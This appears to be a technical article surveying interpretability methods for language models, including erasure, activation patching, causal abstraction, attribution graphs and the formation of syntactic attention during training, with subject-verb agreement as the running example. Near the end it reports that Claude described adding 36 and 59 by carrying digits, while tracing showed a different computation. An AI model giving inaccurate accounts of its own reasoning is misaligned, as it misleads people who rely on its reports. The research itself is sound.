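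Removing a feature can affect predictions of some words much more than others, which an average doesn't show. Without part-of-speech information, BERT's accuracy at predicting masked determiners such as "the" fell from 82% to 17%, but its accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. It often predicted nouns and verbs where grammatical words belonged, such as "rotate" in place of "and".

The effect of erasing a feature also depends on the layer. Erasing phrase boundaries from BERT's middle layers made it somewhat harder for the model to predict masked words, although they seemed useless in the last layer. BERT may use this information early and not need it later. Elazar and colleagues also found that, for words BERT could see, erasing part of speech did the most damage in the upper layers. Tenney and colleagues had placed this feature near the start of BERT's pipeline, but their probes measured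 where the information is easy to read, which need not be where the model depends on it.

### Swapping activations between two sentences

Erasure shows what happens when information is missing. With activation patching, researchers can test a more specific prediction, namely that the model will switch to the verb of the other sentence. Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose that the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is" comes to 4 after "The keys to the cabinet" and −3 after "The key to the cabinet". A researcher runs the model on the singular sentence, but at one layer replaces the hidden state at "key" with the hidden state at "keys" from the other run. The difference is now 2, so the model prefers "are". The patch has moved the preference most of the way from one sentence to the other:

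share restored = (patched − original) / (source − original) = (2 + 3) / (4 + 3) ≈ 71%

The remaining 29% may be due to information that heads in earlier layers had already copied from the subject to later words. For example, if a head had copied "singular" from "key" to a later word before the patch, the patch would not have changed that copy.

Researchers can therefore trace the information by patching one layer and position at a time. A patch at "key" before the first layer restores 100%, because the sentences differ only in that word. A patch at the same position after the last layer restores nothing, because the model predicts the verb from the hidden state at "cabinet". The information moves from "key" to "cabinet" in the layers where the effect of patching fades at "key" and grows at "cabinet". Yao and colleagues measured the 83% figure for the agreement circuit in pythia-1b in the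 same way, except that they patched the whole circuit at once.

The shares from separate patches need not add up to 100%. In Pythia-70m, Solinsky and Pakhomov swapped individual features of the word vectors between sentences such as "The man in the park" and "The men in the park". For eight of the features, swapping each one alone moved the verb preference between 20% and 63% of the way towards the singular, and these shares add up to about 350%. A score of 71% therefore doesn't mean that a component accounts for 71% of the effect.

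The effect can also depend on the direction of the swap. The strongest of these features moved the preference 63% of the way when the researchers gave the plural sentence its singular value, but only 26% in the opposite direction. The strongest feature in Gemma-2-2b showed a similar difference, with 47% and 25%. In Llama-3.1-8b, however, the swap towards the plural had the larger effect, at 67% compared with 33%.

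### Causal abstraction and the search for a direction

Researchers often want to test a complete account of how a model does something, and causal abstraction gives them a standard for doing so. They write the account as a simple algorithm with named variables and match each variable to a part of the network. The account is correct if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect on the output as changing the matching part of the network. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) compares a neural network to the weather or an economy, which also have huge numbers of interacting quantities that people can only understand at a higher level. The paper presents the theory as a protection against "just-so" stories that have nothing to do with a model's internal workings.

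For the cabinet sentence, the algorithm might have one variable, N, for the subject's grammatical number, and a rule that the verb must match N. If a researcher takes the value of N from "The keys to the cabinet" and inserts it while the algorithm processes "The key to the cabinet", the algorithm outputs "are". The researcher then makes the same swap in the network, at the place that is supposed to hold N. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps for which the network gives the same verb as the algorithm.

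To do this, the researcher has to know where the network holds N. Geiger and colleagues proposed a way to find the place by training, which they called distributed alignment search. In its simplest form it looks for one direction a, of length 1, and swaps only the part of the hidden state that lies along it:

h_new = h_original + (a · h_source − a · h_original) a

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the hidden state at "key" measures −1 along a and the one at "keys" measures 5. The swap adds 6a to the hidden state at "key" and changes nothing else in it. Training adjusts only a, not the model's weights, to make the model as likely as possible to produce the source sentence's verb after the swap. Training a linear probe also yields a direction, but it doesn't use the verb the model produces.

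In *CausalGym*, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) compared this search with six other ways to choose a direction. They created 29 tasks, nearly all from the same collection as the sentence about the farmer and the clerks. Each task consists of pairs of grammatical sentences that differ in one respect, such as one beginning "The guard behind the managers" and one beginning "The guards behind the managers". Other tasks involve the choice between "himself" and "themselves", or the fact that "any" can follow "no consultant" but not "the consultant". They tested models from the Pythia family with between 14 million and 6.9 billion weights.

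They measured a swap's effect as the change in the log odds between the two possible next words. In the invented patching example, the difference between the two words' logits rose from −3 to 2, so the effect would be 5. For each layer, they took the largest effect at any position in the sentence, then averaged these effects over the layers.

Distributed alignment search had the largest effect. On pythia-1b it averaged 10.74 over all tasks, compared with 3.66 for the direction of a linear probe, 3.17 for the difference between the average hidden states of the two sentence types, and 0.03 for a random direction. Many of the directions that probes find do affect what the model writes, which is encouraging for people who use them.

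Arora and colleagues suspected that the search owed part of its lead to its flexibility. They borrowed the idea of a control task from Hewitt and Liang and trained each method to make the model write "dog" for one type of sentence and "give" for the other, an association that the model has no reason to have. Then they subtracted the effect on this arbitrary task from the effect on the real one. The search fell to 3.34, while the probe came out ahead at 4.24. (A score can rise when the effect on the arbitrary task is negative.)

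One of their results for the smallest model shows how misleading the raw effect can be. The model was supposed to continue "No consultant that has helped the taxi driver has" with "ever", or with "never" if the sentence began with "The" instead of "No". It got this right only 38% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Replacing the entire hidden state with the one from the other sentence had an effect of just 0.10, but the search found a single direction with an effect of 5.50. It seems unlikely that the model normally uses that direction to choose between the words. The search had apparently found a new way to push the model towards the desired output, and subtracting the result on the control task left a score of only 1.13.

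The methods' scores were much closer on agreement. For the guard sentences, which pythia-70m always gets right, the search scored 5.83, the probe 4.66 and the difference between averages 4.20. When simple methods and a flexible search get fairly similar scores, as they did here, the model is more likely to be using the feature they found.

### Testing features from sparse autoencoders

The features of a sparse autoencoder need the same kind of test, because its training doesn't take into account which features influence the model's output. In Pythia-70m, Solinsky and Pakhomov first looked for features with clearly different values in singular and plural sentences, then swapped those values to see whether the verb changed. More features responded to plural nouns than affected the verb, so a list of every feature that responds to plural nouns would overstate how many the model uses for agreement.

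To save computation, the researchers tried to predict the effect of a swap from its gradient, which describes how the output responds to a tiny change in a feature. This method was unreliable. In one set of sentences, it missed two plural features that had a strong effect when the researchers made the full swap. It also missed important features in the two larger models, so they had to test every feature of the word vectors, 16,384 in Gemma-2-2b and 32,768 in Llama-3.1-8b.

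Their swaps did help explain a common mistake. In "The boys that the mother", the next verb should agree with "mother", but Pythia-70m copies a feature from "boys" to every word of the clause, and this feature promotes plural verbs. When they removed it from the last word, the model's preference for a singular verb grew stronger.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, tested a much larger set of features, but very simple ones. Each responds to a single word and its close variants, so there is little doubt about what it stands for. They deleted these features one at a time and measured how the logit of the corresponding word changed. For comparison, they deleted other features of similar strength from the same autoencoder. In 178 of 208 layers, across several models and autoencoders, deleting the single-word features lowered the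 logit significantly more than deleting the others. Deletions in early layers mostly disrupted the layers that followed, whereas deletions in late layers changed the output directly.

Features for ordinary nouns made up about half of the total, and deleting one lowered the logit of its word by 0.063 on average, which by itself would reduce the word's odds by about 6%. For numbers and digits, the average drop was 0.522. The test shows that many of these features contribute to predicting their words, but most contribute little, so "necessary" is a strong word for them. It covered only features for individual words, so it doesn't show whether a model needs a general feature for "plural".

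The results varied by autoencoder family. In Llama-based models with LlamaScope autoencoders, the word kept roughly its former rank among the candidates at the same layer after 96% to 98% of deletions. With Google's GemmaScope autoencoders, it did so after 62% to 71% of deletions in two Gemma models and 91% in a third. Cho and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the autoencoders' training and advise researchers to repeat causal tests whenever they switch families. The models also differed, so they may account for some of the contrast.

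### Unnatural activations and backup components

A common objection to interventions is that they can put a model into a state that never occurs when it reads ordinary text. If the output then changes, the cause may be that unusual state rather than the missing feature. For example, when Elazar and colleagues removed enough random directions from BERT, it became almost useless.

Solinsky and Pakhomov found a feature in Pythia-70m that strongly promoted plural verbs when they set it to a high value at the end of phrases like "The man that the dog sees". But when they left the model alone, the feature's value in these sentences did not depend on whether the subject was "man" or "men". The model could respond to the feature but was not using it in these sentences. From then on, they also checked a feature's values without intervention, looking for one range in singular sentences and a clearly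 separate one in plural sentences.

Patching reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. The inserted activation comes from a real sentence, but it may never occur with the rest of the sentence it enters. Swapping along one direction is more likely to cause the problem than swapping the whole hidden state, because it combines parts of two hidden states into one that the model may never have produced. The "ever" and "never" example suggests that a search can exploit such combinations.

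Ablation can also make an important component look unimportant if another part of the network does the same job or takes over when the component is removed. When Elazar and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers could again detect it almost as well as before. Their method removes only what a linear probe can find, and the later layers had evidently rebuilt the feature from what was left. The high recovery rates for LlamaScope features may have a similar cause, with other features compensating for the deleted one.

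Solinsky and Pakhomov found groups of features that behaved almost identically, so a test that deletes one feature at a time could easily underestimate how much the model uses such a group. Researchers can instead remove several components together or patch the entire hidden state at a position, which replaces all the copies of a feature there. Even then, an ablation with no effect is weaker evidence than one with a specific effect, because it is hard to rule out every backup.

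Random controls help guard against both errors. Solinsky and Pakhomov examined a head that carries plural information from the subject to the end of the phrase, and removed 1,024 learned features from its query one at a time. About 11% of these removals cut the flow of information by more than half, which might have suggested that the head used those features. But nearly 12% of removals along random directions had the same effect, so the researchers gave up on these features.

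### Can any algorithm fit any network?

The most fundamental objection is to causal abstraction itself. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under certain assumptions, researchers can match almost any algorithm for a task to any network that solves it if they place no limit on how they translate between the two.

A second algorithm for the cabinet sentence shows why this is a problem. It first checks whether the two nouns have the same number. If they do, the verb agrees with the last noun, and if they don't, the verb takes the opposite number from the last noun. This procedure always gives the same verb as the rule "agree with the subject", but it uses a different intermediate variable. A useful test should reveal which of the two a model follows, but according to the proof, both can fit perfectly.

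The main assumption is that different inputs lead to different hidden states. A sufficiently flexible mapping can then identify the input sentence from the hidden state and assign the algorithm's variable the value it should have. After the swap, the mapping must convert the result back into a hidden state that leads to the right verb, so a second assumption is that such a state exists for every possible output. The other assumptions are that the possible inputs can be listed, that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, and that the network solves the task. In effect, the mapping performs the algorithm and uses the network only to produce the answer.

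Sutter and colleagues then showed that such mappings can be learned in practice. They gave Pythia models sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". They tested an algorithm with one variable, which records the order of the names. With a neural network as the mapping, they reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy even on untrained models with random weights. The mapping also worked for the two smallest trained models, although neither could do the task.

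Distributed alignment search normally uses linear mappings. In a model with 410 million weights, their accuracy rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, whereas the most flexible mapping was nearly perfect from the start, before the model had learned it. The proof does not apply to linear mappings, so researchers could allow only those. This is reasonable if the model stores the feature along straight directions, but Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that models store some features in other ways. A linear test may miss such a feature, while a flexible one may find an algorithm the model doesn't use. They call this a dilemma and recommend choosing case by case.

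Restricting the mapping to one direction is only a partial safeguard, so a control task is useful for linear methods too. In CausalGym, the search produced some effect even in an untrained model, and it could link "dog" and "give" to grammatical categories.

A better reply is to test the mapping on new words. The proof shows that a perfect mapping exists, which Sutter and colleagues compare to extreme overfitting, but not that anyone can learn one that works beyond the training examples. When they used different names for training and testing, their flexible mapping failed. As with probes, a direction for plural subjects is more convincing if it also works for nouns that weren't used to find it.

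## Explaining why a model made one prediction

Interventions on many sentences can show that a model generally uses grammatical number to choose a verb. But developers often ask about a single output, such as why the model wrote "are" rather than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". Because the question is about a choice between two words, a good answer focuses on what favours "are" over "is". It leaves out facts that favour both equally, such as that the sentence needs a verb and that forms of "be" are common.

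*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) introduced methods for explaining why a model predicted one word rather than another. For example, GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Standard methods usually attribute such a prediction to the last word, here "from", which calls for a verb ending in "-ing". The contrastive methods attributed the model's preference for "barking" over "crying" mainly to "dog", and its preference for "barking" over "walking" mainly to "stop", perhaps because "stop" suggests an unwelcome activity.

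### Scoring the words of the input

Input attribution gives every token a score for its influence on the output. Many methods use gradients. The model represents token i by a list of numbers xᵢ, and the gradient ∇ᵢ measures how much an output would change if each of these numbers changed slightly. Let q(are) be the logit of "are". The method called gradient × input multiplies the gradient with the token's own numbers and adds up the products:

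S(xᵢ) = ∇ᵢ q(are) · xᵢ

The contrastive version uses the difference between two logits:

S\*(xᵢ) = ∇ᵢ [q(are) − q(is)] · xᵢ

This is the same as scoring the token for each verb and subtracting one score from the other, so evidence that favours both verbs equally cancels out. Suppose "cabinet" scores 3 for "are" and 3.5 for "is", while "keys" scores 2 for "are" and −1 for "is". "Cabinet" ranks above "keys" in the ordinary explanation of "are", but in the contrastive explanation "cabinet" scores −0.5 and "keys" scores 3.

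Gradients can mislead because they describe only the effect of tiny changes to the input. Bastings and Filippova (2020) point out in *The elephant in the interpretability room* that an important word may have a gradient close to zero if the output has already levelled off. The integrated gradients method reduces this problem by averaging the gradient over several steps between a blank input and the real one. Erasure instead replaces a word's numbers with zeros and measures the actual change in output. It requires a separate run for every word, and the model may react to the strange input rather than to the missing word.

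Yin and Neubig tested their explanations on sentences from BLiMP in which grammar determines which earlier word matters. In "A sketch of lights doesn't appear", as in the cabinet sentence, another noun comes between the subject and the verb, but the verb should depend on "sketch". With gradient × input on GPT-2, an average of 2.3 other tokens scored higher than the subject in sentences like this, which is worse than the 1.9 for random scores. The contrastive version lowered the average to 1.1. When the subject was right next to the verb, contrast didn't improve the gradient methods, which already ranked the subject near the top.

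This test scores explanations by how well they match the grammar, which may differ from how the model made its prediction. If GPT-2 had based the verb on the nearest noun instead of the subject, a faithful explanation would have highlighted that noun and scored lower.

In a second test, which didn't depend on grammar, ten graduate students guessed which of two words GPT-2 had preferred. They were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation, 64.0% with gradient × input and 65.6% with its contrastive version. On examples where the model had made a mistake, the contrastive version raised their accuracy from 48.3% without an explanation to 52.3%, barely better than chance. Developers care most about these cases, so the practical gain seems small.

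The scores can still suggest the cause of an error. When GPT-2 wrote a pronoun of the wrong gender, Yin and Neubig often found that a gender-neutral name or a word of the opposite gender earlier in the text had influenced the model's choice.

### The dispute over attention weights

Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that people should not treat attention weights as explanations, even though they are convenient because the model already computes them. They worked mainly with LSTM classifiers that had a single attention layer. The weights often didn't correlate with gradient-based scores. Jain and Wallace could also replace the weights with very different ones and get nearly the same prediction, so the original weights probably weren't the reason for it.

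Wiegreffe and Pinter (*Attention is not not Explanation*, 2019) accepted the finding about correlation but not the argument from alternative weights. A model learns its attention weights together with everything else. Jain and Wallace had changed the weights separately for each example, without retraining, so they had not shown that any working model would produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation can be useful without being the only one possible.

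One of several proposed tests was to give every word the same attention weight. On a news dataset, this lowered the classifier's F1, an accuracy score between 0 and 1, only from 0.964 to 0.960. The model barely needed attention there, so the dataset could not show whether attention weights explain the model's predictions.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained complete models to make the same predictions as the original with different attention weights. They succeeded, although the new weights could not differ from the originals as much as Jain and Wallace's results had suggested. To test whether the new weights were as informative, they used them in a simple network that processes each word separately. On film reviews, this network scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from the alternative model, even though that model was as accurate as the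 original. The original weights clearly contained information about which words matter. Even so, Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that researchers should be cautious about treating attention as the one faithful explanation, because such alternative models exist.

The two sides of the debate over whether attention explains a model's predictions agreed on more than their papers' titles suggest, and later work mostly strengthened the case for caution. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) reviews a study by Serrano and Smith in which removing the inputs with high attention changed a classifier's decision less often than removing those that gradients ranked highly. The review also shows that the usefulness of attention as an explanation depends on the task, since attention matters less when a model classifies a single text than when it translates one text into another.

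Bastings and Filippova see no good reason for developers to use attention to find out which words influenced a prediction. Gradient methods address that question directly, take the whole computation into account and require little computing power. The two researchers still consider the role of attention heads worth studying.

Attention weights show where a head gets its information. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) calls them a "routing" signal rather than a direct sign that the model uses the information. The study compared cases in which a model followed an instruction not to write a certain word with cases in which it wrote the word anyway. When the model was under strong pressure to write the word, these weights were too similar to tell the two outcomes apart. Average attention to the word in the instruction was 0.012 when the model followed the instruction and 0.011 when it did not, and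 attention to "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases.

Some researchers still use attention as a partial explanation. For example, *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) uses attention weights to highlight sentences in legal cases, then checks whether removing the sentences with the highest weights changes the prediction. With this check, the weights only need to provide a hypothesis about which sentences affected the prediction.

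### Splitting the preference among components

Scores for input words don't show what happens between the input and the output. To find out, researchers can use the fact that the preference for "are" is a sum of contributions from the model's components. If a component wrote the list of numbers c at "cabinet", its direct contribution is

(u_are − u_is) · c

where u_are and u_is are the output vectors of the two verbs. Suppose that the logit of "are" is 4 higher than the logit of "is", which makes "are" about 55 times as probable. The contributions, with invented numbers, might be:

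| Source | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Attention heads | 2.6 |
| Neurons | 1.1 |
| The rest, including the original token | 0.3 |
| Total | 4.0 |

A developer can then break down each row. For example, one head in layer 13 might contribute 2.8 and all the other heads together −0.2, while neurons in earlier layers contribute −0.5 and those in later layers 1.6. The developer might then look first at the head in layer 13, and then at what it copies.

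The logit lens uses the same calculation to track the preference from layer to layer. It multiplies the hidden state after each layer by the output vectors, as if the model ended there. In the invented example, the difference would be −0.4 just before the head in layer 13 adds its output, 2.4 just after, and 4 at the end. The model would have slightly favoured "is" until the head added information from the subject.

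Neither method reveals indirect effects. For example, the neurons that detect the plural "keys" contribute nothing directly to the prediction, because they write their output at "keys" and the model predicts the next word at "cabinet". A developer could find these neurons with activation patching.

The logit lens also assumes that a middle layer already represents information in a form that the output vectors can detect. A hidden state can encode that the subject is plural without yet favouring "are", and the lens then doesn't reveal the plural. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar calculation to find which tokens an internal feature directly promotes, and reports that the results are usually more meaningful in later layers.

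### Attribution graphs

Attribution graphs are meant to show the intermediate steps as well, but feed-forward layers make this difficult. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda) explains that an SAE feature typically combines very many neurons, each with its own nonlinear function, so the resulting circuits can become too large to study.

Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic therefore replace the feed-forward layers with a cross-layer transcoder. An SAE rebuilds an activation from that same activation, but a transcoder takes the input of a feed-forward layer and tries to predict its output. For layer l, with hidden state hₗ, it computes

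aₗ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ₗ hₗ)

ŷₗ = Σ W_dec,ₖ→ₗ aₖ

The list aₗ contains the feature activations, and JumpReLU sets those below a threshold to zero. The predicted output ŷₗ sums contributions from layer l and all earlier layers k, so each feature can contribute to the predicted output of its own layer and every later one. As with an SAE, training favours accurate predictions that use few features.

The replacement is far from a perfect copy of the original model. Ameisen and colleagues tested one with 10 million features, built for a small 18-layer model, and its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. The test was fairly hard because they used only prompts that the original had continued correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

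To study a single prompt, the researchers correct the replacement model by adding an error term wherever the features fail to reproduce the neurons' output. They also copy the attention weights and rescaling factors from the original model and keep them fixed. The corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, though it may compute that output differently.

With these quantities fixed, the input to every feature is a simple sum of links from earlier features, tokens and error terms. The strength of a link from feature s to feature t is

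A(s→t) = aₛ × w(s→t)

where aₛ is the activation of the source and w(s→t) is the weight of the connection. For example, if a "plural noun" feature at "keys" has an activation of 3 and the weight is 0.5, it adds 1.5 to the input of a feature at "cabinet" that promotes plural verbs.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of links, so an algorithm prunes the parts that have little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes, while the share of behaviour the graph explains falls by only 20%. The researchers then group features by hand. When they studied how the model completes the acronym of "The National Digital Analytics Group", they found three features that respond to "digital" in different contexts and grouped them together, because only the initial D mattered.

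The graph is a hypothesis about the original model, so the last step is to change the features in that model and see whether the effects match the graph. To test the method more generally, Ameisen and colleagues removed features and compared the effects on later features with the influence the graphs predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the two orders matched exactly. Predictions were reasonably good one layer after a change but much worse after many layers.

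### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. The model completes one of their prompts, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", with "Austin". It could have memorised this answer, or it could have first worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin.

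The graph contained two routes from "Dallas" to "Austin". In one, features for "Dallas" activated features for "Texas", which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The other was a more direct link.

The interventions supported the two-step route. When the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features became weaker, but the features that promote naming a capital hardly changed, and the model output other state capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model output "Sacramento". This swap is particularly convincing because a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not have produced the capital of California.

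They also intervened as Claude wrote the couplet in which it appeared to plan the word "rabbit". They suppressed the features for "rabbit" and the alternative "habit" and strengthened one for "green". The last word changed only when they did this at the line break before the second line. The planned word also influenced the words before it. In "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", the "rabbit" features helped promote "like".

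To test whether this result held beyond one poem, the researchers inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems. The model ended the line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. But they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. The model may not always plan, or the transcoder may lack features for some words.

The researchers roughly estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present the successful cases as proof that certain mechanisms exist, not as a representative sample. Even a successful graph captures only a small part of what the model does.

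### Tracing ordinary neurons

Training a transcoder takes a lot of compute, and the transcoder introduces errors of its own. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) showed that researchers can also find small circuits among a model's ordinary neurons. The main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, using prompts such as "The secretaries near the cars", which should continue with "have" rather than "has".

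They scored every neuron's influence on the difference between the two verbs' logits, using 300 pairs of sentences for each type of sentence. They kept the neurons with the highest scores and set all the others to their average activation. On new sentences, they then measured how much of the original preference remained:

faithfulness = (circuit − baseline) / (full model − baseline)

Each term is a difference between logits, and the baseline is the result with all neurons set to their averages. About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness. In the reverse test, setting only these neurons to their averages removed almost all of the preference. The model has more than 450,000 neurons, so the circuit is very small, though attention heads also help move information to the verb.

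Two changes in method explain why earlier studies found neurons less suitable. Those studies often used the output of a feed-forward layer, which mixes all its neurons' contributions. Measuring the neurons' activations before they are mixed made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues also replaced integrated gradients with a method called RelP, which treats curved functions and attention weights as fixed for a given input. With both changes, circuits made of neurons were about as small as circuits made of SAE features.

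They then repeated the Dallas experiment with the chat version of Llama. They found 257 neurons by tracing and picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. These 23 fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Strengthening or weakening the neurons changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. On 50 similar questions, adjusting a single neuron in layer 23 could switch the answer from the capital to the state in most cases.

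A different model and a different method led to similar steps, which is encouraging. But the researchers already knew which groups to look for when they chose the 23 neurons, so the match is less independent than it seems.

The finding fits Goodfire's later evidence that most neurons have a main function, but it doesn't prove that neurons are always the better choice. Ameisen and colleagues had found that transcoder features did better than neurons on all their measures. Arora and colleagues reply that this comparison used only neurons above a certain activation and did not simply run the same tracing method on neurons. They recommend testing any new kind of learned feature against ordinary neurons.

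### Where the explanations break down

Error terms are the most visible gap in an attribution graph. They influence other parts of the graph, but nobody can interpret them or trace where they come from. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model refused a request for malware despite the scrambled spelling and capital letters. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not tell how the model had recognised the request as harmful. The method may fail on the unusual inputs that a developer most wants to understand. Circuits of ordinary neurons avoid this problem because they don't rely on a reconstruction.

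Because both methods fix the attention weights, researchers can trace what information a head moved but not why. One prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt". The graph shows that the model wrote "Sally" because the name had occurred before, but not that a head found the name by looking for what had followed "Aunt" the first time. According to Ameisen and colleagues, gaps like this make many graphs essentially useless.

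Explanations of agreement probably have the same gap. A graph for the cabinet sentence could show plural information moving from "keys" to "cabinet", but not why the attention head gave more weight to "keys" than to the nearer noun.

Attribution graphs also leave out inactive features by default, although a feature's inactivity can be the reason for an output. If a model treats the singular as the default, as Solinsky and Pakhomov concluded, a graph for "The key to the cabinets is" could easily omit the main reason for "is", which is that no feature marked the subject as plural. Ameisen and colleagues suggest comparing pairs of prompts to find such features, which again makes the explanation contrastive.

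Even a pruned graph takes considerable time to read. People have to label the features and decide which ones belong together, and they make mistakes. For the problem 36 + 59, the researchers at first thought a feature represented sums that end in 5, when it represented adding numbers that end in 6 and 9. Anthropic has released its tracing tools as open source, together with graphs it had not yet analysed, so producing graphs is evidently easier than understanding them. When Arora and colleagues built graphs from neurons, they needed about 100,000 links to reach 80% faithfulness on the agreement task, and they consider even the neurons too numerous for a person to interpret easily.

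Asking a model how it reached an answer can produce a wrong explanation, though it is much quicker than tracing the computation. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. Their graph of the computation instead showed one path estimating the size of the sum and another working out its last digit.

A correct explanation of one prediction may not apply to another. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but each feature was active on only some. A developer who traced "are" in the cabinet sentence might likewise find a feature that promotes plural verbs after phrases with "to" but not after "The keys that the man lost".

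Other features are surprisingly general. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic references. In one reference, the model had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of a journal that first appeared in 1960. This amounts to adding 36 to 1959, and the model correctly predicted 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

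## Watching linguistic features form during training

The methods described so far study a model after training. They can show that an attention head in pythia-1b carries the grammatical number of "keys" to "cabinet", but not why training produced that head or whether the model could have learned agreement without it. To find out, researchers need checkpoints, copies of the model saved at different points in training.

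In *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), Saphra argues that it is hard to distinguish a useful analysis from a pleasing story without knowing how the model developed during training. Her first example is the cuckoo. For centuries, Europeans thought a bird with a cuckoo's egg in her nest was a gracious host, and only the study of evolution showed that she had been tricked.

Researchers can misjudge the role of a structure they find in a trained model. It may be a leftover that helped early in training but no longer does, like the human tailbone. It may be a side effect that never helped, or it may have mattered only as a step towards something else. Some structures also compete, so a model that relies heavily on one may never fully develop the other.

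Saphra applies this to the idea that words close together in a syntax tree have similar hidden states, which researchers test with structural probes. In "My uncle drove me to a football match", "football" and "match" are neighbours in the tree, but they are also a common phrase, and that alone could explain the similarity. She finds the syntactic explanation more convincing because models learn local patterns first, and they learn longer dependencies more easily when they can build them from short, familiar phrases.

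She doesn't think every claim about a model needs evidence from its training. For example, researchers can establish from the finished model that a neuron is active on plural nouns. Causal claims need interventions even when researchers have studied the training. She advises repeating an analysis on several checkpoints, which usually takes little extra work.

### Suppressing syntactic attention in BERT

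Saphra also worked on *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023), which describes an experiment that changed the training itself. The experiment was on attention heads in BERT that give high weights to grammatically linked words. One head might connect verbs with their objects, and another nouns with their adjectives.

To measure this pattern, the researchers treated each attention head as a simple parser. For each word, they found the other word connected to it by the highest attention weight, in either direction, and took that as the head's prediction of which word the first one depends on. They chose the most accurate head for each type of link and calculated the share of all links that these heads predicted correctly. They measured grammatical ability separately, with the sentence pairs in BLiMP.

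Researchers trained BERT from scratch with three random seeds, which determine the starting weights, among other things. In all three runs, syntactic attention rose abruptly as BERT's loss, or prediction error, fell steeply. Syntactic attention then levelled off. Accuracy on BLiMP, a grammar benchmark, rose sharply only after the attention pattern had formed.

This order suggests that grammatical ability depends on syntactic attention, but both could depend on something else. Among 25 BERT models trained with different seeds, those with more syntactic attention were no better at grammar, which is evidence against a connection. Removing the syntactic attention heads from a finished model wouldn't settle the question, because this could make the model worse even if its grammatical ability didn't depend on them. For example, other components might have learned to cancel out a leftover signal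 from the heads, and would do damage without that signal.

Chen and colleagues therefore manipulated the pattern during training, by adding a term to the loss:

new loss = prediction loss + λ Σ γ(i, j)

The sum runs over all pairs of grammatically linked words, and γ(i, j) is the highest attention weight between words i and j in any head, added over both directions. A positive λ penalises syntactic attention and a negative λ rewards it. The table shows averages over three runs. Lower loss is better, and guessing would score 50% on BLiMP.

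| Syntactic attention | Loss, 100,000 steps | BLiMP, 100,000 steps | Loss, 300,000 steps | BLiMP, 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% | 1.55 | 75% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 2.17 | 77% |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 1.76 | 62% |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 1.55 | 76% |

With a constant penalty, the sudden improvement in grammar never came. The penalty also made BERT worse at predicting words, but that can't fully explain this result, since the models with the reward had an even higher loss and still did as well on BLiMP as the ordinary ones. The experiment is therefore much better evidence of a causal link than the order of events alone.

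Chen and colleagues call syntactic attention necessary for handling complex grammar, but the penalised models still scored above chance, so BERT can learn some grammar without it. Grammatically linked words are often close together, and the penalty also reduced attention to nearby words in general. The researchers accept that the real cause might be something closely associated with syntactic attention.

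Models trained under the penalty also learned a competing strategy, which seemed to make more use of distant words. Their loss began to fall quickly after about 6,000 steps, earlier than in ordinary training. When the researchers lifted the penalty after 3,000 steps, syntactic attention formed sooner and more strongly than usual, and the loss at 100,000 steps was slightly lower. When they lifted it much later, syntactic attention no longer rose suddenly. The worst time to lift the penalty was in the middle of the shift to the competing strategy.

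By 300,000 steps, the benefit of a short delay had disappeared. A developer could have used the delay to reach a given loss a little sooner, but not to get a better final model.

### How Pythia learns to write "are"

Models that predict the next word may not develop as BERT did. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* followed the choice between "is" and "are" in Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million weights. At first, the models nearly always chose "is", the more common word. Between about 128 and 512 training steps, they began to match the verb to the nearest noun. They improved on all types of sentence only after that.

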